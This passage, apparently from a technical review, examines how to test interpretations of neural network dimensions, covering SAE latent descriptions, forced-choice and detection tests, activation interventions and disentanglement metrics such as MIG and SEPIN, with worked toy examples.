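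In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found individual SAE latents whose descriptions failed on other kinds of text. They used publicly available SAEs for the language model Llama 3.1 8B, with descriptions that another model had written from activating samples. One latent was described as responding to exposure to hazards or influential experiences, but it was also strongly active on "exposure" in a sentence about photography. Another, described as "references to coffee", was active on the first letters of "coffin". Presumably the samples behind these descriptions included little text about photography or funerals.

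Not every latent failed. A different coffee latent, from a middle layer, was active on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and say they lacked the resources for a representative test, so their results show that such errors exist but not how common they are. A more informative study would compare the top samples of randomly chosen SAE latents across several collections, with annotators who don't know which samples are which.

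Someone can also change the top samples on purpose. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* that a model's developer can alter its neurons' top images while largely preserving the model's accuracy. A grid of top images alone is therefore poor evidence when the developer has a reason to mislead.

### Sampling the whole range and a second dataset

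Sampling the whole range takes only a few images. In the two-class example, five images, one chosen at random from each fifth of the range, have a 99.8% chance of including at least one B, whereas the top 20 have a chance of about 0.5%. Real second meanings may be rarer, so several samples per group are better than one. A judge should see each group separately as well as mixed with the others. If the groups have different themes, it is worth testing how much each part of the range affects the output before choosing a theme as the label.

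The second dataset should come from a different source, not from another random part of the first. Street or indoor scenes would be a reasonable choice for a vision model trained on photographs of single objects. The same sampling applies to the second dataset, because someone who compares only the top samples of the two datasets can confuse a change of theme with a change of activation strength. If the second dataset has a different theme at much lower activation values, the dimension may respond most strongly to a concept that this dataset lacks. If the values are similar, the dimension probably has either two meanings or one broader meaning that covers both themes.

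Both sets of results, including any themes that don't match, belong in the report, along with the activation values and the number of active inputs in each dataset. For neuron 221, that would mean reporting the songs, the dates and the objects pulled from pockets. A reader could then see that "song meanings" describes the Quora questions that activate the neuron most strongly, rather than the neuron itself.

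## Testing the interpretation by prediction and intervention

Someone who looks at a grid of top-activating images and decides that a dimension responds to white tail feathers has chosen that reading to fit the grid, so the grid can't also be used to test it. The reading can be tested by what it predicts about other inputs. If it is right, a new photograph of a bird with a white tail should activate the dimension more than one of a bird with a dark tail. A person who has only the written description should be able to tell active images from inactive ones. A newly made picture of a white tail should activate the dimension, and raising the dimension's value inside the network should have an effect that involves white tails. Any of these predictions can fail, as long as the researcher settles on the reading before seeing the test inputs.

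### Predicting which of two images activates the dimension more

In a forced-choice test, the judge studies reference images and predicts how the dimension responds to new ones, whereas an intruder test only requires comparing samples with one another. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) first tried this on the inner layers of an image classifier in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. For each channel of InceptionV1, participants saw the nine images that activate it most and the nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. The ten participants were right 92% of the time when the reference images were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images generated to excite the channel. Without reference images, they were close to the chance level of 50%. In a second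 experiment, with 23 participants, accuracy was 91% with all 18 photographs and 73% with a single strongly activating one.

Borowski and colleagues took the two new photographs from opposite extremes of the activation range to estimate the best accuracy people could achieve. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* used the same task for its nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses. With reference photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, although the largest model had 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. Accuracy dropped sharply when the new photographs activated the unit less extremely. A score of 80% or 90% therefore shows that people can tell the top of the range from the bottom, but not that they understand how the unit responds to images in between.

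People can also predict correctly by relying on a correlated cue. If a dimension responds to dogs' eyes, someone who believes it responds to dogs' faces will nearly always choose the right photograph, because faces have eyes. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task that separates such cues. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a channel and covered part of each with a plain square, placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy activates the channel more.

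Participants were right 60% of the time without reference images and 66% to 68% of the time with them, whether the images were photographs, synthetic or a mixture. Seeing nine top-activating photographs improved accuracy by only six or seven percentage points over what people could guess from the picture itself, for example by assuming that the main object matters. People evidently find it much easier to tell what kind of image activates a channel than which part of the image is responsible.

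### A benchmark with look-alike pairs

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) made the forced choice harder by pairing images that look alike. They trained SAEs on the image patches of two vision models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, using two datasets of birds (NABirds and CUB), one of cars, and ImageNet. For each combination of model and dataset, they left out latents that were dead, very common or often active on backgrounds, and randomly selected 1,000 of the rest. They tested each latent on five pairs of images. The two images in a pair had to be more similar overall than 99% of random pairs, but one had to activate the latent strongly and the other less than 15% as much.

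The judge was the AI model GPT-5.6-Terra. It chose between the two images after seeing a one-sentence description of the latent or a set of example images. The top images came with a heatmap of the active regions, and the bottom images were those with the lowest activation. The reconstructions were versions of the top images that the researchers had generated after turning the latent down and up. The table gives the judge's accuracy in percent, with 50 being chance:

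| Dataset and model | Description | Top | Top and reconstructions | Top and bottom | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
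| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Given only the top images, the judge was wrong about a third of the time or more on birds and cars. Bottom images helped most, adding 4 to 7 points on those datasets and about 2 on ImageNet. One likely reason is that every image in a bird dataset shows a bird, so an inactive image resembles the active ones and rules out many interpretations, whereas an inactive ImageNet image may show something unrelated. Adding reconstructions to the top and bottom images gained another 1 to 2 points on birds and cars. A gain that small could be noise in any one row, but it appears in all six. On ImageNet, the reconstructions made little difference or made the results worse.

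The judge may also be partly matching images to the examples by appearance, without working out which property the latent responds to. In a smaller test on 200 latents, it scored 72.9% with all the example images but 67.1% with a sentence that the same model had written from them. The gap could also arise because one sentence leaves out too much.

### Using the description as a classifier

A description should be enough on its own to separate inputs that activate a latent from inputs that don't. In the detection test of Paulo and colleagues, a language model reads a latent's description and a set of passages, then marks the passages it expects to activate the latent. The description then works as a classifier, which can produce false positives and false negatives.

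Suppose a dimension is active on 500 of 10,000 images, and someone who has seen the top 20 describes it as "close-ups of dogs' faces". In fact it responds to dogs of any size and, more weakly, to wolves and foxes:

| | Active | Inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the description | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Doesn't fit | 405 | 9,495 | 9,900 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The description's precision is the share of fitting images that are active, 95/100 or 95%. Its recall is the share of active images that fit, 95/500 or 19%. Its $F_1$ score is therefore 0.32. (Precision and recall swap when the dimension is used to predict a class, as with the $F_1$ scores for ImageNet classes, but $F_1$ stays the same.) Accuracy would hide the low recall because 95% of the images are inactive. The description classifies 95.9% of the images correctly, but a description that fit no images would still get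 95%.

The top samples could not have revealed the low recall. If the close-ups activate the dimension most strongly, all 20 images in the grid come from the 95 in the upper left cell. The grid would look the same whether the cell below contained no images, for a recall of 100%, or 4,000 images, for a recall of 2%. The grid can't establish the precision either, because close-ups that fail to activate the dimension never appear in it.

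Detection can reveal the low recall if the test inputs come from the whole activation range. Paulo and colleagues use 100 active passages, ten from each decile, and 100 inactive ones. In such a test, the description of the dog dimension would match about 19 of the active images and almost none of the inactive ones, for an accuracy of 60%. If all the active images came from the top 50, the accuracy would be almost 100%.

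However, a test with equal numbers of active and inactive inputs inflates the scores of broad descriptions. A description that fits 80% of a latent's active passages and 5% of the inactive ones has a precision of 94% in a balanced test. But according to Paulo and colleagues, a given latent is active in less than 0.01% of contexts, and at that rate fewer than 0.2% of the passages that fit the description would be active. Random inactive passages are also easy to reject, and Paulo and colleagues say that the choice of inactive examples needs more work. As with intruders, near misses such as cats' faces would make the test harder.

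Detection scores agree moderately well with human ratings. When people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted particular passages, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.59 with detection scores and 0.69 with scores from fuzzing, a version in which the judge decides whether the right tokens are marked. Running both is useful because a description that includes the right word but omits the necessary context can score well on fuzzing and poorly on detection.

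### Failures that the scores miss

Kim and colleagues used DECODE to examine all 16,384 latents of an SAE trained on Gemma 2 9B. Three language models had each written a description of every latent, and each description had scores for detection, fuzzing and the similarity between its embedding and those of the passages. Three interpretability researchers spent about two hours each sorting the latents into five categories. The shares below are the lowest and highest among the three:

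| Category | Meaning | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The descriptions match the pattern in the samples | 45–51% |
| Noisy activation | The samples have no coherent pattern | 43–46% |
| Missed syntax | The descriptions omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | 0.4–7% |
| Missed context | The descriptions omit a shared topic, domain or tone | 1–4% |
| Incoherent splitting | Two latents divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | 0.1–0.3% |

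These shares are rough because each expert placed only 85 to 106 latents in a final category by hand, and a classifier trained on that expert's choices labelled the rest. As a check, one of the study's authors, with help from the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, relabelled the 233 latents that at least one expert had sorted by hand. Against these new labels, the experts' own labels had an average $F_1$ over the five categories of 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifiers' labels had only 0.23 to 0.29.

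A rule that used automatic measures and fixed thresholds instead of human judgement identified only 10% of the noisy latents in the reference set and classed 58% of them as well explained. Across their sessions, the experts identified 67% to 87% of the noisy latents, counting the classifiers' labels. But they also rejected more good descriptions, so their overall scores (0.37 to 0.41) were only slightly higher than the rule's (0.36).

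The 58% figure probably doesn't apply to SAE latents in general. DECODE steers experts towards ambiguous latents, so the reference set is harder than a random sample. The threshold was also lenient, since a latent passed if its average score was above 0.35, even though random guessing gives 0.5. A stricter threshold might have caught more of the noisy latents but also rejected more good ones.

An expert found one failure only by comparing two latents. The first was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and the second on "state". Each had a sensible description, but the first apparently covered every "sta" word except "state", an exception with no basis in meaning. The first latent's active samples couldn't show this exception, and a detection test would catch it only if the inactive examples included "state".

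### Writing new inputs that should activate the dimension

One of the DECODE experts asked for a way to type in new text and see whether a latent responds. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) automate this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that the latent is active on texts similar to its activating examples. Sensitivity corresponds to the top row of the confusion table, where the latent is active on 95 of the 100 fitting images.

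To get such texts, Tian and colleagues show GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activate the latent, ten from the top and five from a sample weighted by activation, and ask for ten similar ones. They leave the latent's description out of the prompt because, if the model wrote from a description, a failure could be the fault of either the description or the latent. The sensitivity score is the share of the ten new passages that activate the latent. In early trials, adding a description to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

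The main experiment used an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most latents scored well, but among 1,347 latents whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 in an automated test, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. With only ten texts per latent, a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. Some of the 82 may therefore be more sensitive than their scores suggest, but chance can't plausibly explain the 23 scores of 0.2 or less.

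Annotators then checked whether the texts that failed to activate a latent resembled its examples. They rated 62 of these texts, mixed with real activating passages and texts written for other latents, without knowing which was which. They judged 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the real activating passages indistinguishable from the examples, and rated only one failed text unrelated. At least one of the researchers was an annotator, but the blinding makes this less of a concern.

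Average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs, at 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general latent, such as one for mathematics, stays inactive on algebra because a more specific latent is active there. The two widths aren't fully comparable, because Tian and colleagues had to drop latents that were too rare or that no longer activated on the shortened examples. This removed about half the latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger.

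High sensitivity doesn't show that a latent has only one meaning. A latent active on every text would have a perfect score, and so would one that responded reliably to both dogs and cars, if the writing model imitated both. The score also depends on the examples given to the writing model. If ten of the fifteen are top-activating samples, the new texts will mostly resemble those.

### Changing the activation

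All these tests concern only what activates a dimension, and so does replacing patches of an image, as Gupta and Kumar did to check their polysemanticity index. To find out what the dimension does, researchers have to change its value inside the network and see what happens downstream.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested whether latents act as their descriptions suggest. They used a task that GPT-2 performs well, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". For each latent, they looked for the property of the sentence, such as the missing name being Mary, that best matched the sentences on which the latent is active, as measured by $F_1$. They then asked three questions:

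- **Sufficiency:** can the model still do the task if only the latents with a good match remain?
- **Necessity:** does it fail if those latents are removed?
- **Editing:** does exchanging the latents for one name with those for another change the model's answer accordingly?

For SAEs trained on sentences of this kind, keeping or removing the latents with an $F_1$ of at least 0.6 often had much of the expected effect. Editing was less successful. As a benchmark, Makelov and colleagues made a vector for each name by averaging activations over the sentences that contain it in a given role. Swapping one of these vectors for another gave the right answer more than 80% of the time. With the SAEs, they could change the representation of the names' order, but they could change that of the missing name only slightly, even when they altered up to six latents. SAEs trained on general web text also had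 many latents that closely matched a property, but the researchers often had to change 32 or more of them to get a clear effect. A description can be right about when a latent is active even if the latent gives little control over the concept. The researchers tested only one task in a small model and had not tuned the SAEs extensively.

Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words to do with reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple pattern and its detection score is only 0.6. Latents with lower fuzzing scores tended to have effects that were slightly easier to describe. A poor detection score therefore doesn't prove that a latent is meaningless. Comparisons between interventions need to use the same strength, because a strong enough intervention can make a model repeat the same few words, which are trivially easy to describe.

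For images, the reconstructions of Gu and colleagues make the effect of an intervention visible. If $h$ is the vector of an image patch, $z$ the latent's value there and $w$ the direction that the SAE adds for this latent, the changed vector is

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,z\,w$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the latent's contribution, and setting $\gamma$ to 2 doubles it. The changed vectors pass through the rest of the network, and a separate decoder turns them back into an image. For one latent, the top and bottom images suggested pale tail feathers, but they were also consistent with the tail's pose or a bird in flight. Increasing the latent made the tail whiter without changing the pose, which supports the pale-feather interpretation.

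An image reconstructed to show more of a latent doesn't always show more of it. When Gu and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into the network, the latent had moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. The errors could come from the SAE or the decoder. For latents that describe the whole image, which they changed indirectly through combinations of patch latents, the figure was 87.0%. A cruder method, which followed the gradient directly, raised one set of whole-image latents by an average of 342.5 inside the network. But when the researchers fed the resulting images back in, the latents had fallen by 18.5. Anyone who uses reconstructions as evidence should run this check and discard those that fail it.

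An intervention that works as expected may still have other effects. If a dimension responds to both cats and cars, raising it in photographs of cats may well make them more catlike, but the result won't show that the dimension also responds to cars. Gu and colleagues change only the patches where a latent is most active, which keeps the images clean but doesn't show what the latent would do elsewhere. For whole-image latents, they compare the change in the target latent with the average change in all the others. With 4,096 latents, that average would stay tiny even if one other latent changed as much as the target. Listing the latents or outputs that change most, on images from the whole activation range, would make such a side effect much easier to find.

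## Why consistent samples do not prove disentanglement

Prediction and intervention can show what a single dimension represents, but disentanglement depends on all the dimensions together and on the factors that vary in the data.

### Three separate requirements

Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, a review of disentanglement scores, distinguish three properties:

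- **Modularity:** each dimension carries at most one factor.
- **Compactness:** each factor affects as few dimensions as possible, ideally one.
- **Explicitness:** the representation contains every factor of interest, so one can recover each factor's value from it.

Researchers disagree about whether each factor should be encoded in a single dimension, a property called compactness. An angle stored as one number jumps from 360 degrees back to 0, whereas its sine and cosine change smoothly but take up two dimensions. A complex factor such as facial expression is unlikely to fit into one number.

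Top-activating samples mainly provide evidence about modularity. Suppose shape and colour vary independently in a dataset. If a dimension encodes only colour, its top samples should share a colour but differ in shape. If they are all red squares, that is a sign that the dimension also encodes shape. Checking compactness requires comparing dimensions, because one dimension's top samples can't show whether another encodes the same factor. Explicitness is the hardest to assess, because a factor that the network ignores doesn't affect which samples rank highest on any dimension.

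### Two scores and what they need

The mutual information $I(z; v)$ between a dimension $z$ and a factor $v$ is the number of bits that one learns about $v$ by knowing $z$. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, used it to define the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor $v_k$, one finds the dimension with the highest mutual information, subtracts the second-highest value, and divides by the factor's entropy $H(v_k)$. MIG is the average over all $K$ factors:

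$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I(z_{j_k}; v_k) - \max_{j \ne j_k} I(z_j; v_k)}{H(v_k)}$$

Here $z_{j_k}$ is the dimension with the highest mutual information with factor $k$. The subtraction lowers the score if a rotation has spread a factor over several dimensions, or if two dimensions duplicate each other. MIG requires the true value of every factor for every image, so researchers mostly use it on synthetic data. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) estimates the mutual information from 10,000 images, after sorting each dimension's values into 20 bins.

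SEPIN, short for separability and informativeness, needs no factor labels. Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, define it through the information about an image $x$ that disappears when one deletes dimension $i$ and keeps all the others, written $z_{\ne i}$:

$$I(x; z_i \mid z_{\ne i}) = I(x; z) - I(x; z_{\ne i})$$

SEPIN@$k$ averages the scores of the $k$ highest-scoring dimensions. It needs only the images and their features, but the mutual information between an image and a long vector is hard to estimate. Do and Tran note that the score does not measure interpretability, meaning whether a dimension matches a human-defined concept. They call a dimension fully disentangled only if it shares no information with the other dimensions and it and one factor completely determine each other.

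### Two colours and two shapes

For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. A combination code has four dimensions, one for each kind of object, with a value of 1 for that kind and 0 for the rest. An attribute code has two dimensions. One is 1 for red and 0 for blue, and the other is 1 for squares and 0 for circles.

With the four kinds of object as class labels, the combination code has a perfect class consistency rate (the share of a dimension's active images that belong to the most frequent class). Its MIG for colour and shape is 0. Colour has an entropy of 1 bit. When the red-square dimension is on, which happens for a quarter of the images, the colour is certain. When it is off, a third of the remaining images are red and two thirds are blue, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The dimension therefore provides

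$$1 - \tfrac{3}{4} \times 0.918 = 0.311 \text{ bits}$$

about colour. So do the other three dimensions, and the gap between the best and second best is zero. The same goes for shape.

The attribute code has a MIG of 1, because each factor has a dimension that determines it and the other dimension provides no information about it. But half the images that activate the colour dimension are red squares and half are red circles, so its class consistency is only 0.5. Consistent samples are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for disentanglement. A few variations show how far the scores can diverge:

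| Code | Top samples of a dimension | Class consistency | MIG | SEPIN@1 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination code | One kind of object | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribute code | One colour or one shape, otherwise mixed | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribute code rotated by 45 degrees | One kind of object | 0.42 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Attribute code plus ten copies of a red-square detector | Red squares for ten of the twelve dimensions | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
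| Ten copies of a red-square detector | Red squares | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| One dimension with a different value for each kind, plus a dead one | One kind of object | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |

Rotating the attribute code mixes colour and shape but makes the grids purer. One rotated dimension is, up to a constant, the sum of the colour and shape values, so it is highest for objects that are both red and square.

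Adding ten copies of a red-square detector to the attribute code raises the average consistency from 0.50 to 0.92, although the copies add no information and lower both other scores. On their own, the ten copies have perfect consistency but give the same output for a blue square and a red circle.

MIG can also miss entanglement. In the last row, a single dimension carries both colour and shape, which violates modularity, but MIG is 1 because no other dimension carries information about either. *FAVAE* (2019), which proposes a method for disentangling sequences, reports this problem on simple data and excludes such cases from its experiments. SEPIN is even higher for this dimension than for those of the attribute code, because deleting it loses all the information in the code.

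Suppose the objects also vary in size, independently of colour and shape, and the attribute code gains a dimension equal to the size. This dimension is active on every image, so its class consistency is 0.25, the lowest possible. Its top samples are large objects of all four kinds, which may seem unrelated to a viewer who isn't thinking about size. But the dimension encodes only size, no other dimension encodes size, and the attribute code's MIG stays at 1. Even a viewer who notices that the top objects are all large can't tell from them whether the dimension follows size over its whole range or is only active above a certain size.

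One could object that the combination code seems entangled only because of the choice of factors. If the factors are instead four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the object is a red square, the combination code's MIG is 0.85 and the attribute code's is 0. The combination code's MIG is below 1 because the answers are related; an object that is a red circle can't also be a red square. Cui and colleagues use this kind of definition, so with the four kinds of object as classes, both dimensions of the attribute code would count as the conflicting features that their method aims to suppress.

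*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an electric circuit with a temperature, a resistance, a current and a voltage. You can measure all four separately, but only two can vary freely, because temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage. Whether a representation should contain all four or just two depends on the purpose, and you can't tell which from the representation, so a claim of disentanglement is incomplete without a list of factors.

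### The evidence for non-negative features

Wang and colleagues report disentanglement on ImageNet-100 as SEPIN values multiplied by 100. The best non-negative dimension scores 7.43 and the best ordinary one 0.88, but the averages over all dimensions (0.48 and 0.47) differ by no more than one standard deviation.

These scores therefore add up to about the same total in both models, but they are distributed very differently. The top 100 dimensions account for about 39% of the total in the non-negative model and 7% in the ordinary one. This difference supports a claim about a small set of dimensions, not about the whole representation.

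Wang and colleagues explain that the advantage is larger among the top dimensions because the learned features also include noisy ones. Do and Tran similarly point out that if two models each have five disentangled dimensions, but one has five noisy dimensions and the other fifteen, the first scores higher on a plain average even though the two are equally disentangled. They therefore also propose WSEPIN, which weights each dimension by how informative it is. WSEPIN would have been useful here because it covers all the dimensions without letting the noisy ones dominate.

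More seriously, SEPIN as estimated in this experiment may not distinguish disentangled dimensions from class detectors. The exact SEPIN of the combination code is 0, because any three of its dimensions determine the fourth. But Wang and colleagues estimate mutual information with a contrastive loss, which depends on dot products. Deleting the red-square dimension turns every red square into a vector of zeros. No information is lost, since only red squares have that vector, but the dot products can't reflect this.

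With many negative samples, the paper's formula gives 0.068 for each dimension of the toy combination code and 0.077 for each dimension of the toy attribute code. The exact values, also in natural-log units, are 0 and 0.69. The formula's sign is reversed here because the printed version equates mutual information with the loss itself, which would make the values for useful dimensions negative. The high SEPIN@1 is good evidence that some non-negative dimensions matter a lot for matching two views of an image, but clean class detectors would matter in the same way.

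The researchers also measured MIG on dSprites, a synthetic dataset of simple figures that vary in shape, scale, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. MIG rose from 0.037 to 0.065, a large relative improvement, but both values are close to 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, a factor's mutual information with its best non-negative dimension exceeds that with the second best by only 6.5% of the factor's entropy.

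Wang and colleagues reply that the standard image alterations used in training may not suit dSprites, and they leave this issue for future work. Their explanation is plausible because random cropping changes an object's horizontal position, vertical position and apparent scale, and contrastive training rewards the encoder for giving both crops similar vectors. The encoder may therefore learn to ignore these three of the dataset's five factors. That would help explain the low scores, but it would also mean that the representation fails the explicitness requirement on this dataset.

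### What the identifiability theorem guarantees

Wang and colleagues also prove that non-negative features are "identifiable and disentangled" under certain conditions. Identifiable means that any two optimal solutions are the same apart from the order and scale of their dimensions. The theorem applies to exact minima of one variant of the contrastive loss, under the assumptions mentioned earlier: the images in a positive pair are independent draws from one latent class, there are as many dimensions as latent classes, and every latent class has at least one image that belongs to no other class. The optimal features are then the scaled class probabilities, and the proof that no other solution exists goes roughly as follows:

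1. Any two optimal solutions have the same dot products, so an orthogonal matrix $T$ (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) turns one into the other.
2. An image that belongs only to class $c$ has a single non-zero coordinate. Applying $T$ to its vector gives a multiple of row $c$ of $T$.
3. The new vector can't have negative coordinates, so row $c$ can't either. Every class has such an image, so $T$ has no negative entries at all.
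4. An orthogonal matrix without negative entries can only reorder the axes.

This is an advantage over ordinary contrastive learning, whose objective allows any rotation. But the theorem concerns latent classes, not attributes such as colour and shape. In the toy dataset, if a positive pair is always two images of the same kind of object, the latent classes are the four kinds. The combination code is then the only optimum, up to scale, and it has a class consistency of 1 but a MIG of 0 for colour and shape. The attribute code isn't optimal, because it gives red squares and red circles a positive dot product.

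The condition on the number of dimensions also matters. When there are extra dimensions, Wang and colleagues suggest filling them with zeros, which gives an optimal solution but no longer the only one. For example, replacing a dimension $\phi$ with two dimensions, $0.6\,\phi$ and $0.8\,\phi$, leaves every dot product the same because $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. Both copies would have the same perfectly consistent top samples, so the theorem does not rule out duplicates when there are extra dimensions.

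To test the assumption that every latent class has an unambiguous example, the researchers counted the active dimensions for each CIFAR-10 image. About 70% of the images had fewer than 20 active dimensions, and the sparsest 16 had two each. The researchers consider the assumption approximately true, given that training is noisy. But no image had just one active dimension, and the sparsest 16 can involve at most 32 dimensions between them. The counts show that the features are sparse, but not that every latent class has an unambiguous example.

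### The 2019 impossibility result

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning disentangled representations from unlabelled data is impossible without further assumptions. Suppose independent factors $z$ generate the images. There are then infinitely many ways to transform $z$ into other variables $\hat z$ that have the same distribution but are completely entangled with $z$, meaning that changing one factor in $z$ changes every variable in $\hat z$. Both sets of variables can generate exactly the same images, so the images alone don't determine which set is the true one, and a representation that is disentangled for one set is entangled for the other.

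Rotating two independent, normally distributed factors with equal variance by 45 degrees produces two new variables that are also independent and normally distributed, but each mixes both original factors. The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as uniform ones.

The toy dataset has a simpler version of the same ambiguity. Suppose an object is "matched" if it is a red square or a blue circle. Half the objects of each colour are matched, so a code with one dimension for colour and one for matching has a SEPIN of 1 bit per dimension and a class consistency of 0.5, just like the attribute code. Its MIG for colour and shape is only 0.5, because neither dimension alone provides any information about shape. People find colour and shape more natural, but the frequencies of the four kinds of object give no reason to prefer that description.

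The theorem implies that a label-free score such as SEPIN, which depends only on the images and the features, gives the same result whether $z$ or $\hat z$ is the true set of factors. The top-activating samples also stay the same, so a viewer who decides that a grid shows one factor is relying on prior ideas about what the factors are.

But the impossibility theorem doesn't show that disentanglement is impossible in practice. Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally converge to the right solution. The impossibility theorem also doesn't contradict the theorem for non-negative features. Contrastive training uses pairs of images as well as single ones, and the choice of alterations determines which differences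 the method learns to ignore. The theorem for non-negative features also assumes discrete latent classes, whereas the impossibility proof concerns independent factors with a continuous distribution. The impossibility result does imply that any guarantee of disentanglement has to come from such assumptions, which a grid of consistent samples can't confirm.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six methods based on variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress images into a few numbers and reconstruct them. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed. If the seed matters as much for contrastive models, the difference between 0.037 and 0.065 on dSprites could be partly luck. The published table gives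 no standard deviations for these two values.

### Whether disentanglement metrics agree

Replacing the grid with a disentanglement metric helps only if the metric is reliable. Locatello and colleagues compared six metrics, including MIG. All except Modularity, which checks whether each dimension depends on at most one factor, correlated strongly with one another on dSprites and two of its variants, but only mildly on the other four datasets. Carbonneau and colleagues add that even correlated metrics may not select the same model. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019), a theoretical analysis, concludes that existing metrics do not guarantee high scores for disentangled representations and low scores for entangled ones.

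The disagreement is worse for contrastive features, which typically have many more dimensions than VAE features. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (Cao, Nai et al., 2022) tested 1,000-dimensional features from methods that use positive pairs but no negatives. MIG tended to underestimate disentanglement, because one dimension is less likely to stand out among a thousand. Metrics that train a classifier on the features tended to overestimate it. One of them, the FactorVAE score, gave an untrained network with 1,000 dimensions 61.4 out of 100 on dSprites, close to the scores of many trained VAEs with ten dimensions.

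Cao and colleagues therefore proposed a metric, MED. It takes the mutual information between every dimension and every factor, divides by each factor's total, and measures how concentrated each dimension's shares are on one factor. BYOL, one of the contrastive methods, scored 31.3 on dSprites, close to the best VAE's 35.8. On Shapes3D, a dataset of rendered 3D scenes, BYOL scored 6.0 and the best VAE scored 56.1. When the researchers kept only the two most disentangled dimensions for each factor, BYOL's scores rose to 53.7 on dSprites and 19.7 on Shapes3D.

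Cao and colleagues conclude that the representations these contrastive methods learn contain a well-disentangled subset of dimensions but are not fully disentangled. This resembles the SEPIN results for non-negative features, where only the best dimensions clearly improved. However, Cao and colleagues used the factor labels to find the subset, and picking the best of 1,000 dimensions raises the score even if they differ partly by chance. Choosing the dimensions on one half of the images and scoring them on the other half would reduce this bias.

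Recent work has not resolved the disagreement. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), Roy, Misra and colleagues trained 90 models with six architectures on five datasets. No architecture was best on all five. Within each dataset, models with higher DCI disentanglement, which measures whether each dimension helps predict only one factor, tended to have dimensions that affected the reconstructed image less.

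Joshi and colleagues tested the metrics on artificial codes, so that they knew the right answer and training couldn't affect it. They found that every metric failed in at least one common situation:

- DCI disentanglement stayed perfect even when the code had lost nine of ten factors, because it doesn't test explicitness.
- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each factor with the dimension that tracks it best, reached 0.97 for an entangled code when the factors were strongly correlated.
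- A linear prediction score, $R^2$, coped with correlated factors, extra dimensions and random codes. But it measures only whether some linear combination of dimensions predicts each factor, so it can't distinguish the attribute code from its rotated version.

Joshi and colleagues show that when a code has no connection to the data, its expected MCC grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \ln m / n}$ for $m$ dimensions and $n$ samples. With 2,048 dimensions, the expected MCC is about 0.12 for 1,000 images and 0.39 for 100. A random code of the same size, scored on the same images, is therefore a useful control for a disentanglement metric, just as random directions are for a grid. No single metric covers all three requirements (modularity, compactness and explicitness), so a study that claims disentanglement should also report each one separately.
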